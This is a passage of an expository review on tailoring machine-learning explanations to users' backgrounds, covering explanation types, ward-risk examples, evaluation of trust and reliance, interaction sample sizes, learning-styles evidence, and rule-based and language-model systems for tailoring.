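# Tailoring explanations of machine-learning recommendations to users' backgrounds: methods and evidence

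## What can be tailored in an explanation, and to what about the user?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that studies how to show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Such a model learns patterns from past records and applies them to new cases, often combining its inputs in ways too complex for anyone, including its builders, to follow directly. An explanation is a simplified account of what drove the output. A recommendation is any output that a person receives as advice, such as a diagnosis, a risk score, a loan decision or a film suggestion. A generic explanation is the same for every user, while a tailored one changes with recorded or inferred information about the user, such as their medical training or age.

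### One patient, three readers

Hospitals already use models to identify patients who are about to get worse. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) describes one that estimates the chance that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. It uses 55 items from the patient's record, including heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood lactate, with readings from various times since admission.

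Suppose a model of this sort gives the average ward patient a risk of 4% and one particular patient a risk of 19%. An explanation method divides the 15-point difference among the inputs: extra oxygen +7, breathing rate +5, heart rate +4, lactate +2, young age −3. (The figures are invented.)

A data scientist checking the model would want that list mostly unchanged, with the sign and size of each contribution, the 4% starting point and the name of the method used to calculate the contributions. The ward doctor might get this: "High risk of deterioration within 24 hours. Main contributors: oxygen requirement and breathing rate, then heart rate and lactate. Age lowers the estimate. This is a statistical score, not a diagnosis." The patient might be told: "A computer program that checks everyone's measurements has picked you out for a closer look, mostly because you need extra oxygen and are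 breathing fast. This does not mean that you will get worse. Your doctor will talk to you about what happens next."

*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes XstrAI, a system for explaining predictions of diabetes and stroke risk. It keeps the prediction, the patient's values and the contribution of each value in a single record that later steps are not allowed to change. Language models then plan and write a version for a clinician, a patient or a data scientist. All three versions draw on the same reasons, though the patient's includes fewer of them. The plan can change the order of the reasons, the level of detail, the tone, the terminology and the cautions. Patients see no raw values, and factors they can act on are listed earlier, so body mass index may come before age even where age contributed more to the prediction. This order suits a patient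 deciding what to do, but a reader who assumes that the first reason counted most will misunderstand the model.

### Kinds of explanation

All three versions above rest on a *feature attribution*, which gives each input a share in pushing the output up or down. The best-known method is probably SHAP. It measures how much the prediction changes when an input is added to each possible combination of the other inputs, and takes a weighted average of those changes. The shares add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and the average. In an example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a patient has a 15% risk where the average is 10%, with age adding 2 points, blood pressure adding 4 and current medication taking off 1. LIME, the other common method, fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one for cases close to the one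 being explained. The shares describe associations that the model has learned, and Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that an input with a large share may be a stand-in for an unmeasured cause.

A *counterfactual* explanation lists changes to the inputs that would have changed the answer. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less supplied oxygen and a higher systolic blood pressure would together have taken the patient out of the top 5% of risk. "Less supplied oxygen" here describes a patient who needs less, but a relative at the bedside might read it as an instruction to turn the oxygen down, which could do serious harm. A doctor would be unlikely to make that mistake.

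A *rule* lists conditions that are enough to produce the output. In the same study's example, the conditions are lactate above 1.4 about 20 hours after admission and, about five hours later, supplied oxygen above 21% (roughly the share in ordinary air), a breathing rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92. While those conditions hold, changing anything else is unlikely to bring the patient below the high-risk threshold.

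*Similar past cases* work by comparison: the system shows earlier patients whose records resemble this one, usually with what became of them.

A *plain-language account* mostly puts the other kinds of explanation into everyday words. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, send a SHAP chart, the numbers behind it and a description of each variable to a language model, which writes the text. In their liver-disease example, the reader learns that AST had the most influence on the model and that AST is an enzyme whose high levels may indicate liver damage. The information about influence comes from the liver model, while the biology comes from the language model's general knowledge and has no effect on the liver model. The biology is probably more helpful to a lay reader, which is one reason to keep the two sources separate.

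These kinds of explanation answer different questions, so choosing among them is itself a way to tailor an explanation to a reader. Someone refused a loan may care most about what would have changed the decision, while an auditor may care most about which inputs had the most influence on it.

### Personalising the recommendation and personalising its explanation

A recommender can personalise its recommendations without personalising its explanations. *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*, by Conati, Verbert and colleagues, discusses a music recommender that does this. Listeners set six sliders for the musical qualities they want, the system proposes songs, and a "why" button opens a bar chart comparing a song with the listener's settings. The bars differ between listeners only because the recommender works from those settings. The chart's design, its level of detail and the way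 to open it are the same for everyone. The explanation would be tailored if it also depended on something else about the listener, for instance if the system showed the chart unasked to people who tend to avoid effortful thinking.

The ward model's score, by contrast, depends on the patient and stays the same whoever reads it, so only the explanation can vary with the reader. A film service already has its user's viewing history, but a hospital model has data about the patient and none about the doctor, so tailoring an explanation to the doctor requires information that the model has no other use for. Schneider and Handali (2019), in *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning*, found that earlier work had tailored explanations almost exclusively where personalisation was already part of the model's task, as in shopping recommendations, where a customer's reviews could inform both the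 recommendation and its explanation.

### Why a single explanation came into doubt

The simplest argument for tailoring is that users differ in background knowledge. Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that a model as simple as linear regression with a few inputs may be clear to someone with university training in machine learning but a black box to someone who never studied linear algebra. They treat explaining as reducing a user's surprise at a prediction, and measure an explanation's effect as the conditional mutual information between explanation and prediction, given the user's background. The same explanation can therefore have a large effect for one user and none for another who could have predicted the output without it.

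Even users who understand the statistics may find an explanation unhelpful. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, imagine a system that advises changing a drug dose and supports the advice with the scores "age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08, kidney function +0.15". A clinician may understand what these scores are and still not know why the new dose makes clinical sense for this patient, because the scores describe the system's computation rather than the reasons for the treatment. This idea is much older than machine learning. Meske and colleagues connect it with philosophers who held that what counts as an explanation depends on who is asking and what they want to know, and the builders of medical expert systems ran into the same problem decades ago.

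In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) released AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit with eight explanation methods and a taxonomy to help people choose the one that suited their purpose. A follow-up paper, also called *AI Explainability 360* (2021), calls the people who deal with an AI system "consumers" and sorts them into "personas". Practice has lagged behind in some areas. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a systematic review, reports that every study it covered produced explanations for highly technical readers such as AI developers, without considering how clinicians or patients would interpret them.

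All this gives good reason to think that any single version of an explanation will fail some users, but it helps less in deciding what to vary. Schneider and Handali set out to address that question.

### What can change, and what it can depend on

In their scheme, a designer can adjust three properties of an explanation. *Complexity* covers the number of reasons, the length of a rule, the depth of a decision tree, and the number of relationships between inputs that the reader has to keep in mind. *Prioritisation of decision information* is the choice of which reasons or examples to show. *Presentation* is the choice of form, such as numbers or colours, a picture or a sentence. Given later work, it is useful to list vocabulary, order and timing separately. The table applies all six to the ward.

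| What can change | On the ward | What about the user might decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | Two reasons, or a long ranked list | AI training, subject knowledge, willingness to spend time |
| Choice of reasons | Past cases of children, if the reader is a paediatrician | Subject knowledge, the evidence the user normally goes by |
| Visual or verbal form | Bar chart, coloured table, short paragraph | AI training, purpose, preference |
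| Vocabulary | "FiO2", "oxygen requirement" or "extra oxygen" | Subject knowledge, native language |
| Order | Largest contribution first, or changeable factors first | Purpose |
| Timing | With the alert, always on screen, or behind a button | Momentary state, past use of the system |

Choosing reasons to suit the user can make an explanation unfaithful, meaning that it no longer reflects what drove the model's output. Schneider and Handali give the example of a picture of a bird that a model has recognised mainly by its body. A user who identifies birds by their heads might find it more natural to see the eyes and beak highlighted, but that highlighting is unfaithful if the model would not have reached its answer from the head. If two features mattered equally to the model, showing the one the user cares about loses little faithfulness. Simplifying the words or replacing a chart with a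 sentence is less risky, because the reasons can stay the same.

The scheme has four headings for the user. *Prior knowledge* covers both AI training, meaning what someone has learned about how these models work, and subject knowledge, meaning what they know about the matter being decided. People often have one without the other. The data scientist in the ward example has plenty of AI training but may not know what a worrying lactate level is, while the doctor is in the opposite position. *Decision information* is the evidence a person would use to make the decision unaided. *Preferences* include how much detail someone likes and how long they are prepared to read. *Purpose* is what the explanation is for, which may be finding a fault in the model, justifying a decision or discovering something new. Schneider and Handali add persuasion to these purposes, with recommender systems in mind.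 It fits poorly under a heading about the user, because the wish to persuade usually belongs to whoever runs the system.

The 2019 scheme has no separate heading for personality or demographics, and it covers a user's earlier experience with the system only briefly. Conati and colleagues give personality a much larger place. They separate long-term traits, such as cognitive abilities and personality, from short-term states, such as attention or confusion, which can change within minutes. A system can use states to tell when a user needs help, and may be able to use traits to choose what kind. For example, it might stop offering explanations to a user who looks confused, or try a version with less text if it also has evidence that the user reads poorly.

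Demographics are a less direct basis for tailoring explanations. Language is easy to tailor to, and ContextualSHAP has a setting for it, but age, gender and culture don't directly indicate what a person knows or how they read a chart. They serve as proxies for schooling, eyesight or familiarity with computers, and measuring those directly seems preferable where a system can.

### Tailoring to a group and tailoring to a person

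Most of the systems described so far sort users into groups. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) presents a general framework with three profiles. Machine-learning engineers get technical detail, performance figures and raw output; subject experts get the content in the terms of their field; and non-technical users get everyday language with examples. ContextualSHAP has only two reader levels, "general" and "expert", where "expert" means a specialist in the subject. The word could easily suggest another kind of knowledge in other systems, so it helps to know what the reader of any "expert" explanation is supposed to be expert in.

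A user group such as "doctors" can also be too broad for one explanation to suit everyone in it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review of AI decision support for that specialty, notes that an endoscopist may need to see where the lesion is and which features point to competing diagnoses, whereas a pathologist may want evidence that can be traced back to the tissue.

Explanations can also be tailored to an individual rather than a category of users. Two doctors with the same training may look for different symptoms when they diagnose the same disease, and an individually tailored explanation could begin with the symptoms each doctor relies on. This requires a user model, which is the system's record or estimate of what the user knows, wants or is like. Building one requires effort from the user and some loss of privacy. The tailoring can happen once, with the user setting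 constraints before the system generates anything, or it can go back and forth as in a conversation. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020), a different paper from the toolkit's despite the shared title, takes this distinction from Schneider and Handali.

Sorting users by role is comparatively easy, since a hospital login already shows who is a nurse and who is a consultant. But each role assumes a particular combination of AI training, subject knowledge, purpose and personal stake, which does not fit everyone in that role. A cardiologist who writes code in the evenings gets less technical detail than they could use, and a nurse who is herself the patient gets an explanation written for people who don't know what lactate is.

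## What result would show that tailoring works?

A nurse who falls ill might learn more from an explanation written for clinicians than from one written for patients, or she might find it cold and alarming. To find out, researchers must choose an outcome to measure and another explanation to compare it with. Studies vary widely in both, and some common choices can make a tailored explanation look useful when it is harmful.

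### Outcomes and their measures

| Outcome | Usual measure | Example from the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding | Questions with right answers | "Would the score rise or fall if the patient breathed more slowly?" |
| Perceived understanding | Self-rating | "I understand why the system picked out this patient" (1 to 7) |
| Trust | Questionnaire about attitudes to the system | "I have confidence in this system's warnings" (1 to 7) |
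| Satisfaction | Rating of the explanation or the experience | "I liked this explanation" (1 to 7) |
| Decision quality | Share of final decisions that are right | Patients whom the doctor rightly moves, or rightly leaves where they are |
| Over-reliance | Share of wrong advice that the user follows | False alarms that the doctor acts on |
| Under-reliance | Share of right advice that the user rejects | True alarms that the doctor dismisses |

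Ratings are easy to collect, but they are weak evidence of understanding because a patient can feel that everything is clear and still get the questions wrong. Trust is a similarly weak measure because it may not match what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and treated trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. A doctor may follow a system they distrust because there is no time to check it, or accept wrong advice from one they trust.

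Over-reliance means little for a film suggestion, which has no agreed right answer. Researchers who study recommender systems often instead measure persuasion (whether the explanation gets people to try the film) or "effectiveness", which roughly means helping people choose well. Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024), in *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, found that some papers assessed effectiveness by the quality of people's choices, while others asked people how effective the explanation was. Effectiveness results from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

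### How trust can rise while decisions get worse

Suppose a model advises on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. Each case has two possible answers, so anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right one. One group of people sees a generic explanation and another sees a tailored one. (These figures are invented.)

| | Generic | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 5.8 |
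| Right advice followed | 68 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 6 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Under-reliance | 15% | 10% |
| Over-reliance | 30% | 80% |
| Right decisions | 82 | 76 |

If a study measured only trust, the tailored explanation would look like a success. It also reduces under-reliance. But people now accept 16 of the model's 20 mistakes, perhaps because reasons in familiar terms make any recommendation sound sensible, and they make six fewer right decisions than people with the generic explanation. Following every recommendation would have produced 80 right decisions; people with the generic explanation did better than that, and people with the tailored one did worse. Tailoring has therefore reduced appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

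The example also shows a weakness in decision quality as a measure. Someone who accepted every recommendation without reading it would score 80, which beats 76, without exercising any judgement. For this reason, most recent experiments ask people for their own answer first, then show the advice and let them change their minds. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of their 22 experiments. It allows two finer measures. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched when they started out wrong and the model was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people kept their answer when they started out right and the model was wrong. Both measures leave out cases where the person and the model agreed from the start, because the advice had nothing to correct.

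Researchers also reported on over-reliance in 13 of the 22 experiments, but on under-reliance in only eight. A tailored explanation that made people more suspicious of every recommendation could look very effective in a study that left out under-reliance.

### When the best version differs between groups

In the next example, the outcome is objective understanding. Equal numbers of novices and experts answer questions about an explanation that has a plain version and a technical version. The percentages of correct answers are again invented.

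| Who gets what | Novices | Experts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version for everyone | 70 | 75 | 72.5 |
| Technical version for everyone | 50 | 85 | 67.5 |
| Better version for each group | 70 | 85 | 77.5 |
| Worse version for each group | 50 | 75 | 62.5 |

If everyone gets the same version, the plain one does best, at 72.5%. Perfect tailoring reaches 77.5%, and the five-point gain comes entirely from the experts. Expertise here is a *moderator*, a characteristic that changes the size or direction of an explanation's effect. The pattern is a *crossover interaction* because novices do best with one version and experts with the other.

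A real system will put some people in the wrong group. If it classifies each user correctly with probability *q*, the average becomes 77.5*q* + 62.5(1 − *q*), or 62.5 + 15*q*. This exceeds the plain version's 72.5% only when *q* is above two thirds. A system that is right 80% of the time averages 74.5%, so it gains two of the five points that perfect classification would add. One that is right 60% of the time averages 71.5%, which is worse than giving everyone the plain version.

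How accurately the system must classify users for tailoring to help depends on the mix of users. If nine users in ten are novices, giving everyone the plain version averages 70.5%, and perfect tailoring adds only one point. Tailoring then beats the plain version only if the system classifies more than about 95% of users correctly. A wrongly classified novice loses 20 points, while a correctly classified expert gains only 10, so a sensible system would use the plain version by default and show the technical one only to users who are at least two-thirds likely to be experts.

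If experts scored 90% instead of 75% with the plain version and nothing else changed, expertise would still be a moderator, because the technical version would lower novices' scores by 20 points and experts' scores by only five. But tailoring would gain nothing, because the plain version would be best for both groups. Giving everyone the plain version would produce an average score of 80%, and switching experts to the technical version would lower it to 77.5%.

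### Three designs, from weakest to strongest

The weakest design is a *correlation study*, in which everyone sees the same explanation and researchers check whether users' traits predict their results. Nimmo and colleagues studied age, gender and personality this way. In the original example, a correlation study using only the plain version would show that experts beat novices by five points. It would not show whether the technical version helped experts, harmed them or made no difference, because nobody would have seen it.

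A *tailored-versus-generic trial* randomly assigns people to tailored or generic explanations. The tailored ones can do better for reasons unrelated to how well they match each person's background. For example, if a hypothetical hospital that gives everyone the technical version tried a perfectly tailored system instead, the average might rise from 67.5% to 77.5%, but giving everyone the plain version would have produced half of that gain. Tailoring should therefore be compared with the best single version, which may not be the one already in use.

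People may also do better simply because they believe that something suits them. *Is it really a neuromyth?* (Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers gave students false results from a test of whether they learned better from pictures or from words. The students scored higher when the materials matched the false result, but not when they matched the true one. A label reading "personalised for you" might work similarly.

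In a *mismatch trial*, everyone receives a tailored explanation, but some people receive one tailored to somebody else. The writing, length and label can be the same in both groups, so a difference in results should come from fit. Researchers have compared sentence orders that suit the reader with orders that suit another person. In the original example, matched users would average 77.5% and mismatched users 62.5%.

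Even a mismatch trial can mislead if it compares only matched and mismatched users. With the changed figures, where experts score 90% on the plain version, matched users still average 77.5%, which is 7.5 points above the 70% average for mismatched users. Yet giving everyone the plain version would produce a higher average than either. The safest plan is to give each version to a random half of each group and report all four averages, so that readers can make every comparison.

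### Lessons from teaching

Researchers have studied tailored teaching for much longer than tailored explanations of models, and they have found one good reason to expect tailoring to matter, the *expertise reversal effect*. Kalyuga, in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, describes teaching techniques that spare a beginner's working memory (the small amount a person can hold in mind at once) but stop helping, or even do harm, once the learner knows the subject. In *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning*, Leung, Low and Sweller found that adding long written explanations to an equation did not help advanced students, who could understand the equation on its own. A paragraph of text under a SHAP chart may be just as superfluous for a data scientist.

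In 2025 Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod published a meta-analysis of the effect that pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* gives its main figures. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with high support than with low support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while learners with a lot of prior knowledge did worse with high support, by 0.428. This is a crossover, and both differences are of a respectable size. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. However, these were studies of teaching, and their results may not apply to a doctor who has ten seconds to read an alert.

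An easy test can produce what looks like a reversal. *Visualizations during arithmetic tasks hamper performance and increase cognitive load in 9-year-olds* compared visual aids with text for strong and weak pupils. On the easier problems, the two groups appeared to respond differently in the statistical analysis. But the strong pupils averaged 9.0 out of 10 with the visual aid and 9.5 with text, which left them almost no room to improve, and the researchers attributed the result to this ceiling. Testing experts with easy questions about an explanation could produce the same misleading result.

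Doubt about tailoring comes from *learning styles*, the idea that some people learn best from pictures and others from speech or text, and that teachers should match their methods to the learner. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) sets out what would prove it. Researchers must sort learners by style, assign teaching methods at random within each group, and give everyone the same test. The best method for one group must then differ from the best method for another. The paper concedes one possible exception, which is that if a method helps one group and makes no difference to the other, giving it only to those who benefit may still be worthwhile. On a ward, for instance, this could save doctors reading time.

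In a very large literature, they found one study that arguably met the standard. Its result depended on data from about a third of the students, and outliers were removed for unstated reasons. A better experiment, by Massa and Mayer, added either text or diagrams to an electronics lesson. Students' stated preferences predicted which kind of help they chose. But the experiment used nearly 20 measures of preference and ability, and found no evidence that matching the help to the student on any of them improved learning. Asking users what they like may therefore be a poor way to tailor explanations.

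Later evidence is slightly more favorable to learning styles. *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis*, a mini-review, found no overall benefit from matching instruction to learning style, but Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger pooled 21 studies and found a gain of about 0.31 standard deviations. Most of those studies did not meet the quality standards they applied, and only 11 of 42 outcome measures (26%) showed a crossover, which they defined as at least two style groups doing better with matching, by any amount. If matching had no effect and the results of two groups were independent, both would come out positive by chance about a quarter of the time, which is close to the rate they found.

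The difference between these two literatures seems to be that expertise reversal research tailors to what people know, which a test can establish, while learning styles research tailors largely to what people say they prefer. That makes subject knowledge and AI training more promising than preferences as a basis for tailoring explanations. General ability is a less certain guide. Pashler and colleagues describe an experiment on fractions in which, on the harder problems, weaker pupils did better with structured teaching and stronger pupils with less structure. In a social studies course, however, weaker students did better on multiple-choice questions after the less structured lessons.

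### Why interactions need so many people

Most experiments on explanations could not detect a modest interaction. Suppose there are *N* participants, half novices and half experts, and half of each group sees each version of the explanation. The *main effect* is the average difference between the versions across everyone. It compares one half of the sample with the other, and its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is 2σ/√*N*, where σ is the standard deviation of individual scores. The interaction is the difference between the versions among experts minus the difference among novices. Each of those differences comes from only half the participants, and subtracting one from the other combines their random errors, so the interaction's standard error is 4σ/√*N*, twice that of the main effect.

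In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman starts from this doubling and assumes that an interaction will usually be about half the size of the main effect. With half the signal and twice the noise, the signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter as large. The ratio grows with the square root of the sample size, so restoring it takes 4², or 16, times as many people. Gelman had made the same assumption in an exam question, discussed under the same title in 2018, in which a study with an 80% chance of detecting its main effect has only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting the interaction.

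*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains that the multiplier depends on whether the effect reverses, disappears or only weakens in one group. A full reversal is comparatively easy to detect, but a partial weakening requires many more participants. The research-methods blog Data Colada calculates that if an experiment needs 100 people to detect an effect, it takes 800 to show that the effect is 70% smaller in another group. In *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, the required sample size rises from 664 to 10,624 as the interaction shrinks from 0.6 to 0.15 standard deviations.

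To support tailoring, a study must show both a significant interaction and that each group does better with the version meant for it. Each group therefore has to be large enough to test separately. In the original example, the technical version helps experts by 10 points and hurts novices by 20. If scores vary equally in both groups, confirming the experts' gain would take about four times as many people as confirming the novices' loss.

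Small studies do report interactions, and Data Colada suggests why. Some researchers divide their participants in different ways until they get a significant result. Others find a significant effect in one group but not the other, and wrongly conclude that the groups differ. If an explanation helps experts by eight points and novices by six, only the first effect may be significant, but the two-point difference could easily be due to chance. Splitting people at the median into "high" and "low" scorers adds to the problem because it treats someone just above the median the same as a top scorer. *The influence of the order and congruency* attributes some failures to find expertise reversal to such splits and to samples whose members all had similar knowledge.

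### Who takes part in the studies

Wardatzky and colleagues surveyed 158 user studies of explanations in recommender systems, from 124 papers published between 2017 and 2022. Researchers recorded participants' ages in 114 of the studies but checked whether age made a difference in only four. They recorded location in 74 studies and analysed it in one, and recorded education in 51 and analysed it in four. They analysed personality data more often. For example, they analysed need for cognition, a person's tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, in eight of the 11 studies that measured it, and mostly found no effect.

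The participants were also rather alike. The typical participant was an educated person in their twenties or thirties who lived in the United States and often used recommender systems. Comparisons by education mostly set well-educated people against even better-educated ones, such as undergraduates against graduate students, so they provide little evidence about users who left school at 16. Research on reliance has a similar lack of variety in expertise. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used lay people, and an experiment without experts cannot test whether experts need a different explanation.

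Wardatzky and colleagues extracted 165 findings on whether some characteristic of the user changed an explanation's effect, but no pairing of characteristic and outcome had more than five studies, and most had one or two. They found only one paper that repeated an earlier study. In it, Nelekar and colleagues reran an experiment on personality and persuasion with participants from India and found an effect of extraversion that the original had not. The new sample was mostly male and the old one mostly female, so gender, country or chance could explain the different result.

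## How do systems tailor an explanation to a user?

These trials require a system that changes an explanation based on facts about the user. Early systems followed rules simple enough to apply by hand. Most recent ones put a description of the user into a prompt and have a language model choose the wording, which produces more natural text but makes it harder to tell exactly what changed and why.

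### An algorithm from 1982

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on antibiotics, could display the rule behind its advice. For one dangerous bloodstream infection it recommended two drugs together, but the rule omitted the reason, that the drugs strengthen each other. A specialist would know this, but a student might not. Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* describes a prototype built to deal with that difference in knowledge. The text is a 1984 reprint of a 1982 paper, and the prototype's algorithm also appears in their 1981 technical report, *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*.

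The prototype reasons along chains of causes that people have entered by hand. Whoever enters a concept gives it two scores, one for complexity and one for importance. Users rate their own expertise, *E*, from 1 to 10. The program then sets a detail level, *D*, which is *E* + 2 unless the user asks for more. It builds an explanation as follows:

1. Mention every concept whose complexity lies between *E* and *D*. Anything simpler is probably obvious to this user, and anything more complex is too much detail.
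2. Always mention the two ends of the chain.
3. Also mention any concept whose importance is at least *E* + 2, whatever its complexity.
4. Where this leaves a gap, link the concepts on either side of it directly.

Their main example is an explanation of how hyperparathyroidism (overactive parathyroid glands) causes kidney stones. The last four columns of the table show what the rules select at different settings of *E* and *D*.

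| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance | 3 to 5 | 3 to 7 | 6 to 8 | 7 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | end | end | end | end |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a chemical messenger) | 9 | 1 | | | | yes |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | | | yes | yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | | yes | yes | |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes, by importance | |
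| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | | yes | yes | yes |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | | | | |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | end | end | end | end |

A user with an expertise of 3 gets the 3-to-5 version, which says that hyperparathyroidism raises blood calcium and that high blood calcium causes kidney stones. If the user asks for more detail, *D* rises by two and the band widens to 3-to-7. The explanation then includes bone breakdown and calcium in the urine, and grows from two causal links to four.

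In the paper's 7-to-9 example, the user asks a narrower question about how hyperparathyroidism leads to bone breakdown. The causal chain in the answer includes cyclic AMP and osteoclasts, and bone breakdown appears only because it is now an end point. If the same user asked about kidney stones, the rules would produce the explanation in the table's last column, which omits bone breakdown and high blood calcium.

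Importance has its own score so that an explanation can include central facts that fall outside the band. In the 6-to-8 setting, high blood calcium is too simple for the band, but its importance score of 8 is just high enough to include it. At an expertise of 7, that score is one point too low.

The rules give odd results at both ends of the expertise scale. The importance threshold is lower for users with less expertise, so the rules as printed would give a complete beginner (*E* = 1) four concepts between hyperparathyroidism and kidney stones, while someone at level 3 gets one. At level 10, they would give only the statement that hyperparathyroidism causes kidney stones. A true expert could fill in the rest, but people who overrate their expertise would also get this shortest explanation, with nothing to show how much was missing.

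The links between concepts also have complexity scores. When a link between two simple concepts is too complex for the user, the program adds a stored sentence about the mechanism. When it explains reasoning from effect to cause, it describes the mechanism and then lists other possible causes. For example, bilirubin in the amniotic fluid suggests that a fetus's red blood cells are breaking down, but the program adds that there are other possible causes, such as the mother's blood entering the fluid after an injury. However, none of the sample answers about kidney stones mentions that the link from calcium in the urine to calcium-based stones is uncertain, even though the program stores a certainty of only 0.5 for it, on a scale where 1 is certain.

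Wallis and Shortliffe report no test with users, so there is no evidence that someone at level 3 understood more from the 3-to-5 version than they would have from the whole chain. Their prototype also had no English interface, and they simplified the typed commands in the published sample dialogues. One advantage of the method over many later systems is that a reader who disagrees with an explanation can find the score that produced it and change it.

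### Filling the user model

That algorithm depends entirely on a single number that users choose for themselves. Asking is easy, but people may misjudge what they know or not bother to answer. MYCIN's users could already get a summary of several rules by typing a number after the command "WHY", but Wallis and Shortliffe found that they seldom did. The single number also covers the whole subject, although a kidney specialist may know little about hormones. The paper suggests separate ratings for different areas, but the prototype doesn't have them.

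A system can instead go by the user's role, which has the weaknesses already described. A short quiz measures knowledge more directly, but it takes the user's time, and a busy ward doctor is unlikely to answer even three questions. In the earlier example, nine users in ten are novices, and the technical version should go only to people who are at least two-thirds likely to be experts. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of experts and 30% of novices can answer any one quiz question, and that success on one question doesn't affect success on the next. Someone who gets one question right is only 23% likely to be an expert. Two right answers raise this to 44%, and three raise it to 68%, just above the two-thirds threshold. But only about half of the experts would get all three right, so the other half would still see the plain version.

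Systems can also infer knowledge from behaviour. Wallis and Shortliffe suggest that a doctor who knows the detailed biochemistry of one hormone probably knows that of others, and that a program should correct its record of a user's knowledge when the user asks about something it had treated as known. Other systems learn from each user's decisions or preferences, or infer a preferred sentence order from the user's past writing. However, behaviour is ambiguous evidence, since a doctor who closes an explanation after two seconds may have understood it at once or given up on it.

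Finally, a system can keep track of what it has already told the user. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for household robots and other devices that deal with the same person over a long time. In the paper's example, a robot puts a birthday cake out on the patio and its owner asks why. The robot chose the patio because the cake must stay cool, it is too big for the fridge, and the patio is cool today. An owner who knows any two of these facts may still be surprised if they don't know the third.

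The robot therefore stores how much evidence it has that the owner knows each fact. The evidence is strongest if the owner stated the fact, weaker if the robot has seen the owner observe it, and weaker still if the robot has acted on it before without the owner complaining. The explanation uses the fact with the least evidence, here the temperature outside. Complexity scores could not have identified this fact, because it is simple. An explanation that gave the most specific rule, about the size of the fridge, would have told this owner something they already knew.

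Spillner and colleagues have not tested the idea on users, and they acknowledge that several facts may lack support at once and that people change their minds. A lack of complaint is also weak evidence of agreement, since the owner may not have noticed where the robot put the last cake. The proposal assumes a robot that reasons with explicit facts and rules, and most learning models do not reason this way. Spillner and colleagues also warn that in medicine and law, giving a complete explanation, or the same one to everyone, may matter more than telling the reader something new.

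### Rewriting with a language model

Systems that tailor explanations with a language model usually start with an attribution method such as SHAP, which supplies the reasons for a recommendation. They add these reasons and a user profile to a prompt, and the language model writes the explanation. A well-designed system then checks the explanation against the original reasons and sends any errors back to the model for correction.

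*EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, uses a language model only to put attribution scores into words, in order to avoid unfaithful explanations. It would be simpler to give a language model a patient's record and risk score and ask why the score is high. The answer would probably be fluent and medically sensible, but it would draw on what usually makes patients deteriorate, which may not be what raised this score.

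ProfileXAI, whose three profiles appeared earlier, also chooses among explanation methods. Corrales and colleagues' system runs SHAP, LIME and Anchor, which produces rules, on each case and automatically picks one using numerical measures of quality. On a set of heart disease records with 13 inputs, explanations from SHAP involved about 8.6 inputs on average, those from LIME 4.2 and those from Anchor 3.5. Small changes to a patient's record also changed SHAP's explanations much more than LIME's. After choosing a method, the system searches a collection of documents, in this case medical articles, for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Users can ask follow-up questions in a chat.

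The choice of method depends on the patient, not the reader, so the same doctor might see a list of contributions for one patient and a rule for the next. This could be confusing, and it means that one of the larger differences between explanations does not depend on the reader's profile.

The evaluation provides little evidence about tailoring. A language model playing the users gave the satisfaction scores, which averaged between 3.7 and 4.1 out of 5 for the three methods. Corrales and colleagues also measured how well SHAP and LIME reflected the heart disease model, but they did this before the rewriting, so they did not establish whether the final text still gave the same reasons. They plan to test the system with people.

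Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, pay more attention to how the profile enters the prompt. Their system, COMPASS, explains plans rather than predictions. In one case study, a planning program divides work on a building site among three robots and a human worker, and the explanation covers the order of the tasks, their cost and the chance of success. The prompt is a template with four gaps:

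- The *profile* can be an AI expert, an expert in finance or administration, or a non-expert. The non-expert wording calls for analogies and simple terms.
- The *level of detail* can be high or concise.
- The *tone* can be technical and formal or casual and conversational.
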